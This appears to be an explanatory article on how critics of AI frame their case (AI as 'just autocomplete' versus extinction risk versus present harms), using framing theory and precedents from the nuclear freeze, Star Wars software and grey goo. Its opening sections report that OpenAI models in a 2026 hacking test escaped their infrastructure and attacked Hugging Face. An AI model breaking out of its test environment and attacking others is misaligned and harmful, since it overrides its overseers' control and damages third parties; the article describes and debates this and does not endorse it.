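# How "just autocomplete" and extinction-risk arguments compete among critics of AI

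## The two frames, and how researchers study movement arguments

Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) who want governments to restrain the companies building it disagree about why. Some argue that the systems are much weaker than their makers claim. They call a chatbot "just autocomplete", software that guesses the next word as a phone keyboard does, and say the harm comes from people trusting it too much. Others argue that AI is, or soon will be, powerful enough to cause mass death or escape human control. Sociologists who study protest call such arguments frames, meaning accounts of what is wrong, what to do about it and why people should act.

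The two arguments came into conflict in the second half of 2026 over an accident at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) gave an early account. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models hacked the infrastructure around the test, got out, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. The immediate damage was limited, but observers described the breach as the first real case of humans losing control of an AI system, which researchers had long feared.

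Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, was furious with OpenAI and drew a different lesson. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), Marcus discussed a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives without result. Marcus wrote that management should go and that the board should be liable if it does nothing. The "so-called rogue agents", Marcus added, "actually do what they are programmed to do". In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) objected to the panic itself, arguing that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents and that commentators who marvelled at their power were accepting the industry's own story.

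By November a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warned in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour and neglect management's decisions risk making the company's defence for it.

All these people want OpenAI to answer for what happened. Some think the company has made something too powerful for it to control. Others think it was careless with a product and now benefits from talk of how powerful that product is. The facts of the case support each side less than it would like. Poor restrictions explain how the agents got out, but they don't show that the agents were weak, and an attack on a working company is hard to reconcile with "just autocomplete". The agents' capability also doesn't excuse the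 people who ran the test.

### AI ethics, AI safety and pause advocacy

Three overlapping groups make most of these arguments. One, usually called AI ethics, consists of researchers and advocates who study the harm AI does to people now through biased decisions, surveillance and exploitative labour. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* dates the field to the mid-2010s and names Timnit Gebru as a leading figure. Google fired her in 2020 in a dispute over a paper that likened language models to "stochastic parrots".

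AI safety is the effort to ensure that advanced AI does what people intend and stays under their control. Justen traces it to internet discussion groups of the 1990s, where the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky was prominent, and to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. The largest funder in that movement, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), has put more than $530 million into work on the risks of advanced AI. Coefficient Giving also funds Justen's employer, as Justen discloses.

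Pause advocacy means campaigning to halt or ban the development of more powerful AI. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for six months. Demands have since grown. On 11 July 2026 protesters marched through San Francisco under the slogan "Stop the AI Race" (Huo, 2026, *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*). That September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

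These are names for groups of people, who mix their arguments and also disagree with their own side. Justen's example is Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, reportedly because they thought OpenAI took safety too lightly. Some in the AI safety camp regard Anthropic as hypocritical for building what it warns about, while others regard it as the cautious competitor that might prevent a disaster. So people who work on AI safety may or may not want a pause.

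### Diagnosis, remedy and motive

The study of frames goes back to the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in 1974 used the word for the schemes of interpretation by which people "locate, perceive, identify, and label" what happens around them. In 1986 David Snow, Robert Benford and two colleagues applied the idea to social movements. They studied how an organisation brings its view of the world into line with the views of the people it hopes to recruit, a process they called frame alignment.

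*Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow 2000), a review of the research that followed, describes four ways of doing it. Frame bridging links two compatible frames whose supporters have had no connection. West German campaigners against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund did this in the late 1980s, when they linked their cause to those of peace, ecology, women's and labour groups. Frame amplification emphasises a value the audience already holds. Frame extension adds the audience's concerns to the movement's own, and frame transformation replaces an old understanding with a new one. AI safety groups have often extended their frames. Justen describes a camp that once concentrated on human extinction and now also campaigns on child safety, job loss and the concentration of power. Benford and Snow report that extension has caused disputes over ideological purity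 and turf in other movements.

In 1988, Snow and Benford added the part of the theory that researchers use most, the idea that a movement has three framing tasks. Diagnostic framing identifies the problem and who is to blame for it. Prognostic framing proposes a remedy and a way to achieve it. Motivational framing gives people a reason to act, and Benford later sorted these reasons into four "vocabularies": how severe the problem is, how urgent it is, whether action will work, and whether acting is a duty. People who agree on the problem may still disagree about who is to blame. Some research suggests that a diagnosis limits which remedies seem reasonable, but Benford and Snow call this an open empirical question.

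Researchers can also count how often people use each of these tasks. In *Framing Social Movements on Social Media*, Mendelsohn, Vijan and colleagues (2023) collected 1.85 million tweets from 2018 and 2019 about guns, immigration and LGBTQ rights in the United States. They labelled 6,000 by hand for stance and for each framing task, then trained a program on those labels to classify the rest. Movement organisations focused far more on remedies and calls to act than journalists or ordinary users did. Diagnosis was much more common in replies and quoted posts than in original ones. The study did not cover AI, but this last result fits the dispute among critics of AI, who argue largely by answering one another online. If the same pattern holds, replying leads them to focus on what is wrong, the question on which they disagree most.

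### Three frames, not two

The dispute over OpenAI looks two-sided, but a sorting by task brings out a third frame. The capability-skeptic frame is the argument that AI is much weaker than claimed and that belief in its power is itself a source of harm. The catastrophic-risk frame is the argument that advanced AI could cause mass death, loss of human control or extinction. The present-harms frame is the argument that AI is already doing damage, for instance through bias, surveillance, lost jobs and pollution, and it involves no view on how capable AI is. In simplified form they compare like this:

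| Frame | Diagnosis | Remedy | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-skeptic | Companies oversell weak systems, and people rely on them too much | Puncture the claims, keep AI out of work it does badly, apply ordinary liability law | Refuse to be fooled, and stop doing the industry's marketing |
| Catastrophic-risk | Companies are racing to build systems that nobody can control | Pause or ban development, agree treaties, require outside testing | Everyone's life is at stake and time is short |
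| Present-harms | Companies and public bodies use AI in ways that hurt people today | Enforce and extend law on discrimination, work, privacy and pollution | Identifiable people are suffering, and known remedies would help them |

The two frames conflict most over how capable AI is. A person cannot consistently believe both that today's systems are far weaker than advertised and that they are about to escape control. But a skeptic could still fear a catastrophe caused by a government giving a bad system control of weapons. Someone could also think that AI is weak now but will be dangerous in ten years, though the agents' attack on Hugging Face has made it harder to maintain that today's systems are weak.

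Skeptics also object that extinction warnings help AI companies, and this objection causes the hostility between the two sides. The technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and repeats a technology's inflated claims. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, reports that many on the left apply the word to warnings like those of Sanders, which they think benefit big technology companies. Two organisations can agree to differ about how good a chatbot is, but sharing a platform is much harder when one of them regards the other's speech as an advertisement for the company it is protesting against.

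The catastrophic-risk and present-harms frames differ mostly in which harm they put first, so a person can hold both without contradiction. The 2023 essay *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* contrasts "doomsayers", who fear a superintelligent machine, with "reformers", who point to racist policing, software that marks down women's résumés, and low-paid contractors in Kenya who do traumatic work for OpenAI. The essay sides with the reformers and warns against letting distant scenarios distract from nearer harms, but it also grants that a civilisation can deal with more than one problem at a time.

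Supporters of the two frames clash over the distraction claim, the claim that talk of AI extinction takes attention, money or policy effort from present harms. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, puts it strongly, describing the press's interest in doomsday as a misdirection from the "much deadlier reality" that regulators no longer function. This is a claim about cause and effect that evidence could show to be false, whereas no finding about newspaper coverage could settle the frames' contradiction over capability.

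All three frames are compatible with distrust of the companies. Justen, writing about the AI safety camp, finds that its members share the complaint that for-profit firms are gathering enormous power without taking responsibility for the harms they impose on everyone else. Marcus could agree with that, and so could the reformers of the 2023 essay. The agreement is limited, however. Many people who fear catastrophe work for the companies, and some think a careful company at the front of the field is the best protection available, whereas a skeptic has no reason to want any company there.

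### Why present harms need a frame of their own

Present harms can grow as AI improves as well as when it fails, so they do not depend on AI being bad at its job. Commentators still often conflate the present-harms and capability-skeptic frames, because many people hold both and both come out of the same universities and politics. Facial recognition that misidentifies Black faces leads the police to the wrong person, but a system that never erred would let them follow everyone. Workers lose their jobs when an employer adopts a clumsy system too early, and a good system would probably displace more of them.

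Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, describes the problems of AI development as "widespread and multiplying" but says none of them involves "a digital demon that kills us all". A reader can accept this and still think the systems are extremely capable. Rejecting the extinction argument is different from calling AI weak, and a good deal of the confusion in the public debate comes from treating them as the same.

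Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. Singh accepts that OpenAI's agents had considerable freedom to choose how to pursue their task, and calls this "delegated discretion". Because OpenAI delegated that discretion, Singh argues, it remains responsible for the conditions that made the breach possible. On this view, a critic can accept that the agents are powerful and still hold OpenAI responsible.

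The distinction also helps in interpreting surveys. People may expect to lose their jobs because they think AI works. If a survey finds that people care more about lost jobs than about extinction, an analyst who files job loss under skepticism could mistake that result for public support for the view that AI is overblown.

### What makes a frame work

In framing theory, resonance means how well a frame works on an audience. Benford and Snow divide it into credibility and salience. Credibility depends on whether a movement's claims fit together and match its conduct (consistency), whether people can point to events that look like evidence (empirical credibility), and what standing the speaker has. Salience depends on how central the issue is to the audience's values, how close it is to their everyday experience, and how well it fits their culture's existing stories.

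A frame has empirical credibility, in this sense, when an audience can read an event as a sign of what the frame alleges, whether or not the allegation is true. The Hugging Face breach gave the catastrophic-risk frame such an event, which it had mostly lacked. Higgins's later correction does not undo that, and Higgins concedes that "the damage is already done."

Much of the dispute is about the speaker's credibility. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He drew attention because insiders seem to know what they are talking about, which is also why peace groups in the 1980s put former defence insiders on their platforms. Ball challenges this assumption in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complaining that journalists hardly asked where such claims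 come from and that the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of its own genius. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Ball cites, objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". A listener who accepts these attacks on the speakers' standing need not consider how likely extinction is.

The catastrophic-risk frame is weakest on consistency, because anyone can ask why people who think AI might kill everybody are building it. Skeptics have a smaller problem of the same kind, because they must explain why such poor software should alarm anyone. Their usual answer, that employers and officials act on what they believe about the software, is good but takes a little longer to state.

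At least one study has directly tested whether frames resonate more when they are close to people's experience. Ketelaars (2016), in *What strikes the responsive chord*, examined how far demonstrators shared the organisers' frames. Frames resonated more when they touched everyday life than when they were abstract, technical or distant, and more when they blamed a specific person or organisation than when they blamed a general actor or an intangible cause. This favours the present-harms frame over the extinction frame, and blaming OpenAI's management over blaming "the AI race". But Ketelaars studied people who had already joined a protest, so the result doesn't show what would move those who stayed at home.

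The theory has a known weakness. Benford and Snow introduce many of their propositions with the word "hypothetically", and they admit that studies of framing contests tend to explain little beyond the tautology that the winners had the most resonant frame. Benford (1997) had already called for systematic empirical studies. Resonance is useful as a list of things to look for, but it can explain an outcome only if researchers measure it before the outcome is known.

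### Disputes inside a movement, and radicals at its edge

In 1993 Benford, who had studied the nuclear disarmament movement in Austin, Texas, distinguished three kinds of frame dispute within a movement: disputes over the diagnosis, over the remedy, and over how to present the case so as to mobilise the most people, which he called resonance disputes. Critics of AI have all three. They dispute the diagnosis when they argue about whether OpenAI's agents were dangerous or merely loose, and the remedy when they argue about whether to seek damages in court or a ban on superintelligence. Two people who both think extinction is likely may still have a resonance dispute about whether to use the word in front of a school board. Polls and experiments can help with that question, but they are nearly useless for deciding whether the agents were dangerous.

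Benford's scheme describes frame disputes within a single movement. When opponents attack a movement's account, researchers call it counterframing. It is not obvious which term fits a skeptic's attack on a pause campaigner. Both oppose AI companies and sometimes support the same bill, but many skeptics think the campaigner unwittingly helps those companies.

The sociologist Herbert Haines's work on radicals raises the same difficulty. He tracked donations to American civil rights organisations from 1957 to 1970 and found that outside donors gave more to moderate groups as Black radicals became prominent. Haines called this a radical flank effect, in which a movement's radicals help or hurt its moderates. Researchers have since tested the idea in experiments, many about environmental protest. It fits pause advocacy well enough, since a demand for a permanent ban could make compulsory outside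 testing look mild. It is a poor fit for skeptics and those who fear catastrophe. Neither group is a more extreme version of the other, so neither can make the other look moderate in the ordinary way.

The theory gives some reason to doubt that a movement can act together without agreeing on the diagnosis. If a diagnosis narrows the remedies people will consider, then a split over how powerful AI is should eventually become a split over what to demand. Bridging links compatible frames, and these two are not compatible on capability. Jürgen Gerhards and Dieter Rucht, who studied the West German campaigns, offered a more hopeful hypothesis: the more problems a frame covers, the more groups it can bring in, provided that people can plausibly connect the problems. For critics of AI, the most likely connection is the companies. Someone who fears losing control of AI and someone who thinks OpenAI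 is disguising negligence can both support an investigation of OpenAI. They may find it harder to stay allied once the investigators report and lawmakers have to choose between a fine and a ban.

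## Campaigns against weapons and nanotechnology, 1980 to 2004

American campaigners against nuclear weapons faced a similar choice between a modest demand and a sweeping one in the early 1980s. Their most popular demand was a freeze, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Kretschmer's *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements* describes the split that followed. Newer recruits cared mainly about the weapons and wanted a moderate electoral campaign for the freeze. The older and more radical peace groups thought the arms race was a symptom of deeper problems, and said a freeze would leave the other causes of war in place.

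### The disarmament groups in Austin

Benford both studied the Austin movement and took part in it, and he found frame disputes throughout. The disputes affected its structure, how its groups treated one another and how members thought of themselves. The textbook chapter *The Role of Ideas* describes a dispute over diagnosis in which some groups wanted to campaign against the underlying causes of the arms race, such as the power of the weapons industry, and others against the politicians and policies that drove it. Critics of AI have much the same argument about whether to blame "the AI race" or OpenAI's management.

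Benford concluded that the disputes both harmed and helped the movement and its organisations. By Kretschmer's account of the study, factionalism became inevitable once the groups ranged from moderate to radical. Groups at both extremes fared worst, fighting their own members as well as other groups, and eventually fell apart. The study covered only one city, and the fighting may not have caused the collapse. Kretschmer cites Diarmuid Maguire's work on the British movement, where the disagreements had existed from the start but became conspicuous only when the movement declined.

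Disputes in other movements often did little damage. In 1981 activists formed the June 12 Coalition to organise protests around a United Nations meeting on disarmament the following June. Its leaders fought over whether to ask only for a freeze or to connect nuclear technology to a long list of injustices, and the factions competed for credit. The demonstrations were still enormous. Ghaziani and Kretschmer (2019), in *Infighting and Insurrection*, argue that researchers should treat infighting as separate from schism because it doesn't reliably lead to one. Organisations can also survive schism. The National Organization for Women split twice in its early days, the first time when conservative members from Ohio walked out of a conference, and it went on to become the best-known feminist organisation in the country.

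The freeze campaign also gives some evidence of how much a coalition should ask for. Organisers of a 1982 referendum in California first asked voters to support a freeze and to move money from weapons programmes to "human needs". When polls showed that they would lose, they cut the second demand, and the measure passed. Patrick Lacefield, who was active in several of the June 12 groups, similarly thought a coalition could include people with every sort of view on Cuba, abortion or the military budget, but could emphasise only a few issues at once. The drawback, according to *Political Mobilization and the Peace Movement in 1980s U.S. Society*, was that the least that all the groups could agree on was "inevitably moderate".

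But a narrow demand attracts fewer people. Kretschmer points out that the movement of the 1980s grew because people could join it over war, pollution, military spending or nuclear power, and no single issue would have brought in as many. A narrow demand can also go out of date. The freeze was a proposed bargain between the United States and the Soviet Union, which dissolved in 1991. *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction* (1996), which compares surveys of American peace groups from 1988 and 1992, shows them moving away from the freeze and towards frames about cooperation among many countries.

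Everyone in these quarrels agreed that the weapons worked. The campaigners who opposed missile defence did not have that advantage.

### A shield that nobody could trust

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence that would destroy Soviet missiles in flight. The programme was officially the Strategic Defense Initiative, but the press called it Star Wars. Critics said that it would not work and that it was dangerous, and often the same people said both. The Los Angeles Times article *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* reported in July 1985 that Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, and other scientists opposed the shield as unworkable and likely to fuel the arms race.

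Bethe also helped make this case for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that campaigns on nuclear arms. He and his co-authors argued that the Soviet Union could defeat the shield cheaply with decoys and extra warheads, and that trying to build it would wreck the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The Union first estimated that the United States would need 2,400 laser satellites, then cut the figure to a few hundred, and defenders of the shield used the correction to question everything else it had said. Skeptics about AI risk the same loss of credibility whenever they name a task that the systems cannot do.

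The computer scientist David Parnas made the most influential technical case. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (The New York Times, 1985) reports that the Pentagon had recruited him, at $1,000 a day, to a nine-member panel on the computing that would run the battle, and that he resigned in a letter dated 28 June 1985 with 17 pages of memorandums attached. The Los Angeles Times called it the first known resignation by a scientist whom the programme had hired.

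In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) argues that testing reveals less about a large program than about a bridge. A bridge responds smoothly to load, so an engineer can test it under a few loads and work out what it will do under those in between. A large program has an astronomical number of separate states, and a small error in one can have any effect at all, so testing some states reveals little about the others. Programmers get round this by letting people use the software and fixing what breaks. They couldn't do that with the missile shield, because they would have to guess what Soviet missiles and decoys would look like, nobody could stage a realistic trial of a full nuclear attack, and the battle would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. Parnas didn't expect artificial intelligence to help, since programs built on rules of thumb are even harder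 to predict.

That December, Parnas told a congressional committee that the country could never have confidence in the software and that it was open to catastrophic failure (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*). Others on the panel thought Parnas had given up too early on a concept that was still in development. Some defenders of the programme went further, saying that its scientific critics were speaking beyond their competence to help a political cause. Parnas had tried to forestall this charge by stating that his conclusions did not rest on "political or policy judgments", and his long record of consulting for the Navy made that easier to believe.

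The complaints that the shield could not stop missiles and that it would alarm Moscow are consistent, because Soviet planners could not know that the shield would fail. No test short of war would settle the question, and if they wrongly assumed failure, the Soviet Union would lose its ability to retaliate. The safe course was to build enough missiles to get through a shield that worked. American planners could not rely on untested software, so they would keep their own missiles and add more to match the Soviet increase, leaving both countries with more weapons and no protection.

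Parnas made this argument too. *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite* (Parnas, 1987), a German article on his reasons for resigning, begins with officials' claim that the shield was a way out of the arms race. Parnas argued that an untrustworthy shield would speed the race up.

The step depends on the rival staying uncertain, which turned out to be its weak point. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev refused to agree to deep cuts in missiles unless the Americans confined the shield to the laboratory. But his own scientists were telling him that cheap countermeasures would defeat it. The next year he dropped the condition and signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles, while the American research continued. Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that the United States never built the shield. So it was reasonable to fear that an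 unworkable system would start a new race, but the Soviets had less reason to race as they came to understand that the system wouldn't work.

### Does the same step work for AI?

A race between governments to build AI is one danger that remains even if skeptics are right that AI is much weaker than its makers claim. A government that thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage will still hurry, and may hand military decisions to systems that nobody has tested properly. A skeptic can therefore support a treaty to slow the race without conceding anything about how capable AI is, and a pause campaigner can support the same treaty for a different reason.

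The argument against missile defense does not give a skeptic reason to fear losing control of AI. In the missile case the danger came from nuclear warheads, which certainly worked, and the shield mattered only because of what people believed about it. Pause campaigners fear what the AI system itself might do. A system too weak to escape control will not escape even if leaders in Washington or Beijing overestimate it.

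Rivals can also learn more about each other's AI systems than Soviet planners could about the shield. Anyone can pay for access to a leading company's chatbot and try it on hard problems, while Soviet engineers could not test the shield by firing missiles at it. The argument applies best to systems that a company or an army keeps secret. Skeptics' main remedy is to correct exaggerated claims about AI, but if they convinced everyone that AI was weak, there would be no reason to race and this reason for a treaty would disappear too.

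Parnas's wording may be more useful to critics of AI than the arms-race step. In introducing its interview with him, Peace Magazine's *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987) quoted his reason for resigning, which was that nobody could build a system "that we could trust". This complaint differs from "just autocomplete" because a computer can be extremely powerful and still do something its designers never intended. In Parnas's account, they would not find out until it mattered. Someone who thinks chatbots are oversold and someone who fears extinction can both agree that the companies cannot verify what their systems will do, though they would still disagree about how bad the surprise might be.

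### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986) the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined machines a few millionths of a millimetre across that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Most of the book is enthusiastic, but Drexler also calculated how fast such machines could multiply. If each machine took a thousand seconds to build another, one machine would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. In under two days, if the raw material lasted, they would weigh more than the Earth. Machines that escaped and could feed on living things might reduce the natural world to what people came to call "grey goo".

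The arithmetic is correct, but it is doubtful whether anyone could make the first machine. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel prize for discovering a new form of carbon, was sure that nobody could. In a 2001 article he argued that a machine's "fingers" would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit where a chemical reaction happens and too sticky to let go of the atoms they had picked up. Smalley and Drexler debated the question in the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said his machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, much as living cells do when they assemble proteins. Smalley answered that the cell's machinery needs water, which rules out most of the materials Drexler wanted to make, and asked what chemistry would work without it. He ended by accusing Drexler and his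 followers of having "scared our children".

Smalley's position should give pause to anyone who thinks that doubting a technology's power is the natural position of its opponents. Smalley was the field's most prominent promoter and had co-founded a company to make carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon that were among the materials whose safety people had begun to question. Dismissing the monster was good for business. In the AI dispute skeptics make the reverse accusation, that the people who talk about the monster are helping business. Both can be true of their own time, and neither settles whether the monster is possible. (Campaigners on climate change met commercial doubt of Smalley's sort on a far larger scale.)

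The ETC Group, a small Canada-based organisation that campaigns on technology and farming, called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. It worried about self-replicating machines, but the moratorium was aimed at products already on sale whose toxicity nobody had checked. The press paid more attention to the machines, which Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* had made famous. When Prince Charles expressed concern in 2003, the headlines were about "grey goo", the popular name for runaway self-replicating machines. In Physics World, a member of the official inquiry somewhat wearily recalled the "banner headlines about the impending doom".

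The British government had asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to conduct that inquiry. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reports that many participants at an early workshop thought self-replicating robots were probably physically impossible, while some wanted more research on whether nanotubes and other small particles harm health. Almost all the safety concerns that people raised with the inquiry were about manufactured particles, according to Times Higher Education's *UK report hails nanotechnology potential, but urges caution vis-à-vis nanoparticles*.

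The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published their final report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, on 29 July 2004. It discussed grey goo in an appendix. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Latest UK findings call for caution, regulation, research*, the inquiry had heard no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and it "would direct regulators at more pressing concerns". The inquiry was more concerned about nanoparticles, and wanted British and European law to treat them as new chemicals, because a substance that is harmless in larger pieces may behave differently when it is small enough to cross cell membranes. Kurzweil Library's *UK study calls for extra safety measures for nanotechnology* (2004) lists the inquiry's other proposals, including lower exposure limits for workers, a research centre on toxicity, and keeping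 the materials out of the environment until scientists knew more.

### What became of the two fears

Drexler helped to end the argument about grey goo. By October 2004 he was saying that nanotechnology could advance without self-replicating machines, as Outsourcing-Pharma's *UK government report warns of potential nanotechnology risks* (2004) reported. The Independent's *The Big Question* later said that Drexler had "disowned" the idea, which overstates his position, because he had said the machines were unnecessary, not that they were impossible. With Drexler no longer pressing the warning and no prototype to point to, the catastrophe dropped out of the policy debate.

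Concern about particles lasted because researchers could test it. Outsourcing-Pharma described a study in which inhaled particles had collected in the lungs and brains of rats, and cited an official estimate that about 2,000 people in Britain were working in universities, research centres and new companies in the field. Action was slow, and Anthony Seaton, a University of Aberdeen professor, complained that the report's questions about toxicity still had no adequate answers. The BBC quoted him as seeing "very little evidence" that anyone had put thought or money into them. On the report's fifth anniversary, the Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark* (2009) gathered essays, including one by Seaton, on what the inquiry had achieved. Specific law came mainly from the European Union. A 2009 regulation made cosmetics companies label nanomaterials on the packet, and since 2020 manufacturers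 registering chemicals have had to supply separate safety data for their nanoscale forms.

The frightening and probably impossible science fiction scenario seems to have drawn attention to the real, more mundane and testable hazard of the particles. The Independent credits Prince Charles's concerns with bringing about the inquiry, which then put the particles on the regulators' list. Corporate Watch (2004), a British group that investigates companies, claimed that the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, had wanted the scientists to declare the technology safe and that the plan had backfired. Publicly, Sainsbury said that debate on major technologies should happen "upstream", before they are widespread (The Register, 2004).

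That is a single case, and the British government had other reasons to be nervous after the public rejected genetically modified food. The campaigners were protected because their demand did not depend on the grey goo scenario. When the experts rejected that scenario, Corporate Watch could still say that the report vindicated the groups who had raised concerns about particles. A campaign that had asked only for a ban on self-replicating robots would have had no argument left. Campaigners for a pause in AI are more exposed, because people who think superintelligence is impossible see little sense in banning it, though compulsory outside testing still makes sense to them.

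### Where AI differs

Nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities, so disarmament campaigners never had to persuade their colleagues that the bomb was real. David Meyer, a sociologist who has written on the peace movement, attributes the first wave of public concern to reports of those effects and to the scientists who had built the bomb and then worked to warn people about it. Austin's activists could quarrel about causes and still march on the same day because they feared the same thing. The history of the freeze is therefore a poor guide to the split between critics who call AI "just autocomplete" and those who warn of extinction. It is more useful for understanding the split between those who want a ban on superintelligence and those who want modest rules, since they often do fear the same thing.

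Skeptics would choose grey goo as their precedent, but the 2004 inquiry dismissed it for lack of evidence, and an inquiry into AI could not dismiss extinction risk for that reason. In 2004 no machine could copy itself even badly, whereas AI systems have now broken out of a test and attacked a working company. An inquiry could still find extinction unlikely, and it would be right to ask, as Smalley asked Drexler, by what steps the disaster would happen. It would have to answer by examining the systems that now exist.

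## Environmental campaigns, 1990 to 2024

In 1990, American environmentalists agreed that pollution was real but disagreed about whose pollution mattered. The large national groups mostly lobbied Congress and sued to enforce environmental laws. *Race, Poverty Issues Grow Among Environmentalists* (Los Angeles Times, April 1990) described smaller groups confronting polluters near their homes with petitions, rallies and sit-ins. In an earlier local protest, in 1982, police arrested more than 500 people in Warren County, North Carolina, a mainly Black county where the state wanted to dump 6,000 truckloads of toxic soil. The protesters lost, but the Los Angeles Times (1991) credited them with making the siting of such dumps a national issue.

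### The letter to the Group of Ten

In March 1990, the Southwest Organizing Project, a grassroots group in Albuquerque, New Mexico, wrote to the heads of the largest environmental organisations, known as the Group of Ten. About a hundred community, church and cultural figures signed the letter. Richard Moore, the group's co-director, had earlier asked the organisers of Earth Day to take up groundwater contamination and uranium mining, and they had told him these weren't relevant. High Country News, a magazine about the American West, describes their reply as perhaps the last straw.

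The signatories objected less to being ignored than to the damage they said the large groups were doing. The Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society had backed a national monument that included 13,000 acres the Pueblo of Acoma considered ancestral land. Other groups were opposing sheep grazing by a successful Chicano business in one of the poorest parts of the country. Campaigns to shut polluting plants put people out of work without giving them a say in the decision. The letter also listed corporate donors, including Exxon, Dow Chemical and Waste Management, and the signatories argued that nobody could represent communities while answering to the companies that had poisoned them.

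The signatories wanted the groups to stop operating in communities of color within 60 days and stay out until people from those communities made up 35 to 40% of the groups' staff. The groups were far below that share. At the National Audubon Society, three of 315 employees were Black, according to National Geographic's *The Activists Fighting Against the Exclusionary History of the Environmental Movement*.

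Michael Fischer, the Sierra Club's director, was irritated at first. He thought the charges were fair to the club but not to him personally. He had been trying to persuade his board to fund communities fighting toxic dumps, and one member had objected that he was turning a conservation group into "a social welfare organization". Fischer decided that the letter would help him win the argument.

In October 1991 Michael Fischer of the Sierra Club went to the First National People of Color Environmental Leadership Summit in Washington, attended by 650 people from more than 300 community groups. They adopted 17 principles of environmental justice, including the interdependence of all species, the right to take part in decisions as equal partners and the right to safe work. The organisers put Fischer and John Adams of the Natural Resources Defense Council on stage, where a panel criticised them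 for three hours and then gave them three minutes to reply. Fischer promised to make environmental justice part of the Sierra Club. At the club's centenary the next year he called for a "friendly takeover" by people of color. He left the job the same year.

### How far the two wings merged

Twenty years after the letter, High Country News asked the recipients what they had changed. The Sierra Club had hired its first environmental justice organiser in 1992 and by then had 12, mostly people of color. The Natural Resources Defense Council had added environmental justice to its mission statement. The National Parks Conservation Association had started a diversity programme in 1996 and ended it in 2003. Fred Krupp, president of the Environmental Defense Fund, generally welcomed the letter but complained that its demand to stop operating ignored good relationships his staff already had.

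These are the groups' own accounts and probably flatter them. Even by these accounts, the Sierra Club's programme cost about $1 million a year, a little over 1% of the club's 2008 revenue, and no other large group had a substantial staff for the work. The president of Earthjustice, which represents environmental groups in court, doubted that the letter deserved all the credit, since "a lot of forces" had been pushing the same way.

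AlterNet's *Greens Get Real* (2000) found that most justice activists still saw their work as only distantly related to mainstream environmentalism. Many had never wanted a merger on the large groups' terms. A reply in High Country News' *Letter of intent* insists that people of color were inviting environmentalists into a wider struggle over economic and social justice, not asking for a place on the environmental agenda. Hiring a dozen organisers may be useful, but it doesn't answer that invitation. Some conservationists thought even hiring organisers went too far. Kevin DeLuca, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, argued that money for wild land was already scarce and that "ecosystems come first".

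The wings of the environmental movement did best when they had a common target. The Sierra Club and local residents both counted the 2008 closure of a copper smelter in El Paso as a victory. The smelter had released lead and arsenic across the Mexican border. But a common target could also divide a community. Environmental groups helped to shut a power station that burned coal from Hopi land, and in 2009 the Hopi Tribal Council symbolically banned several of them for costing the tribe its coal market. Many of the local campaigners against coal were Hopi or Navajo.

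Climate change sharpened environmentalists' disagreement over distant and nearby harm. A law that lets companies trade permits to emit carbon can cut the national total while a particular refinery keeps polluting its neighbours. Friends of the Earth refused to support the climate bill then before Congress partly because, according to its retired president, Brent Blackwelder, the bill would perpetuate toxic hot spots. Both sides thought the climate was warming but disagreed about the remedy.

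### Does doom motivate?

Climate campaigners also argued about whether frightening people makes them act or give up. Health researchers had studied fear for decades. In 1965 Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students leaflets about tetanus, some much more alarming than others. The alarming leaflets made students more likely to say they would get vaccinated, but getting them to the clinic took a map and a specific plan. About 28% of those who received these went, against 3% of those who didn't. Kim Witte's later theory, built on findings like this one, holds that people who feel threatened will deal with the danger if they believe they can do something about it. If they feel helpless, they will deal with their fear instead, often by denying the danger.

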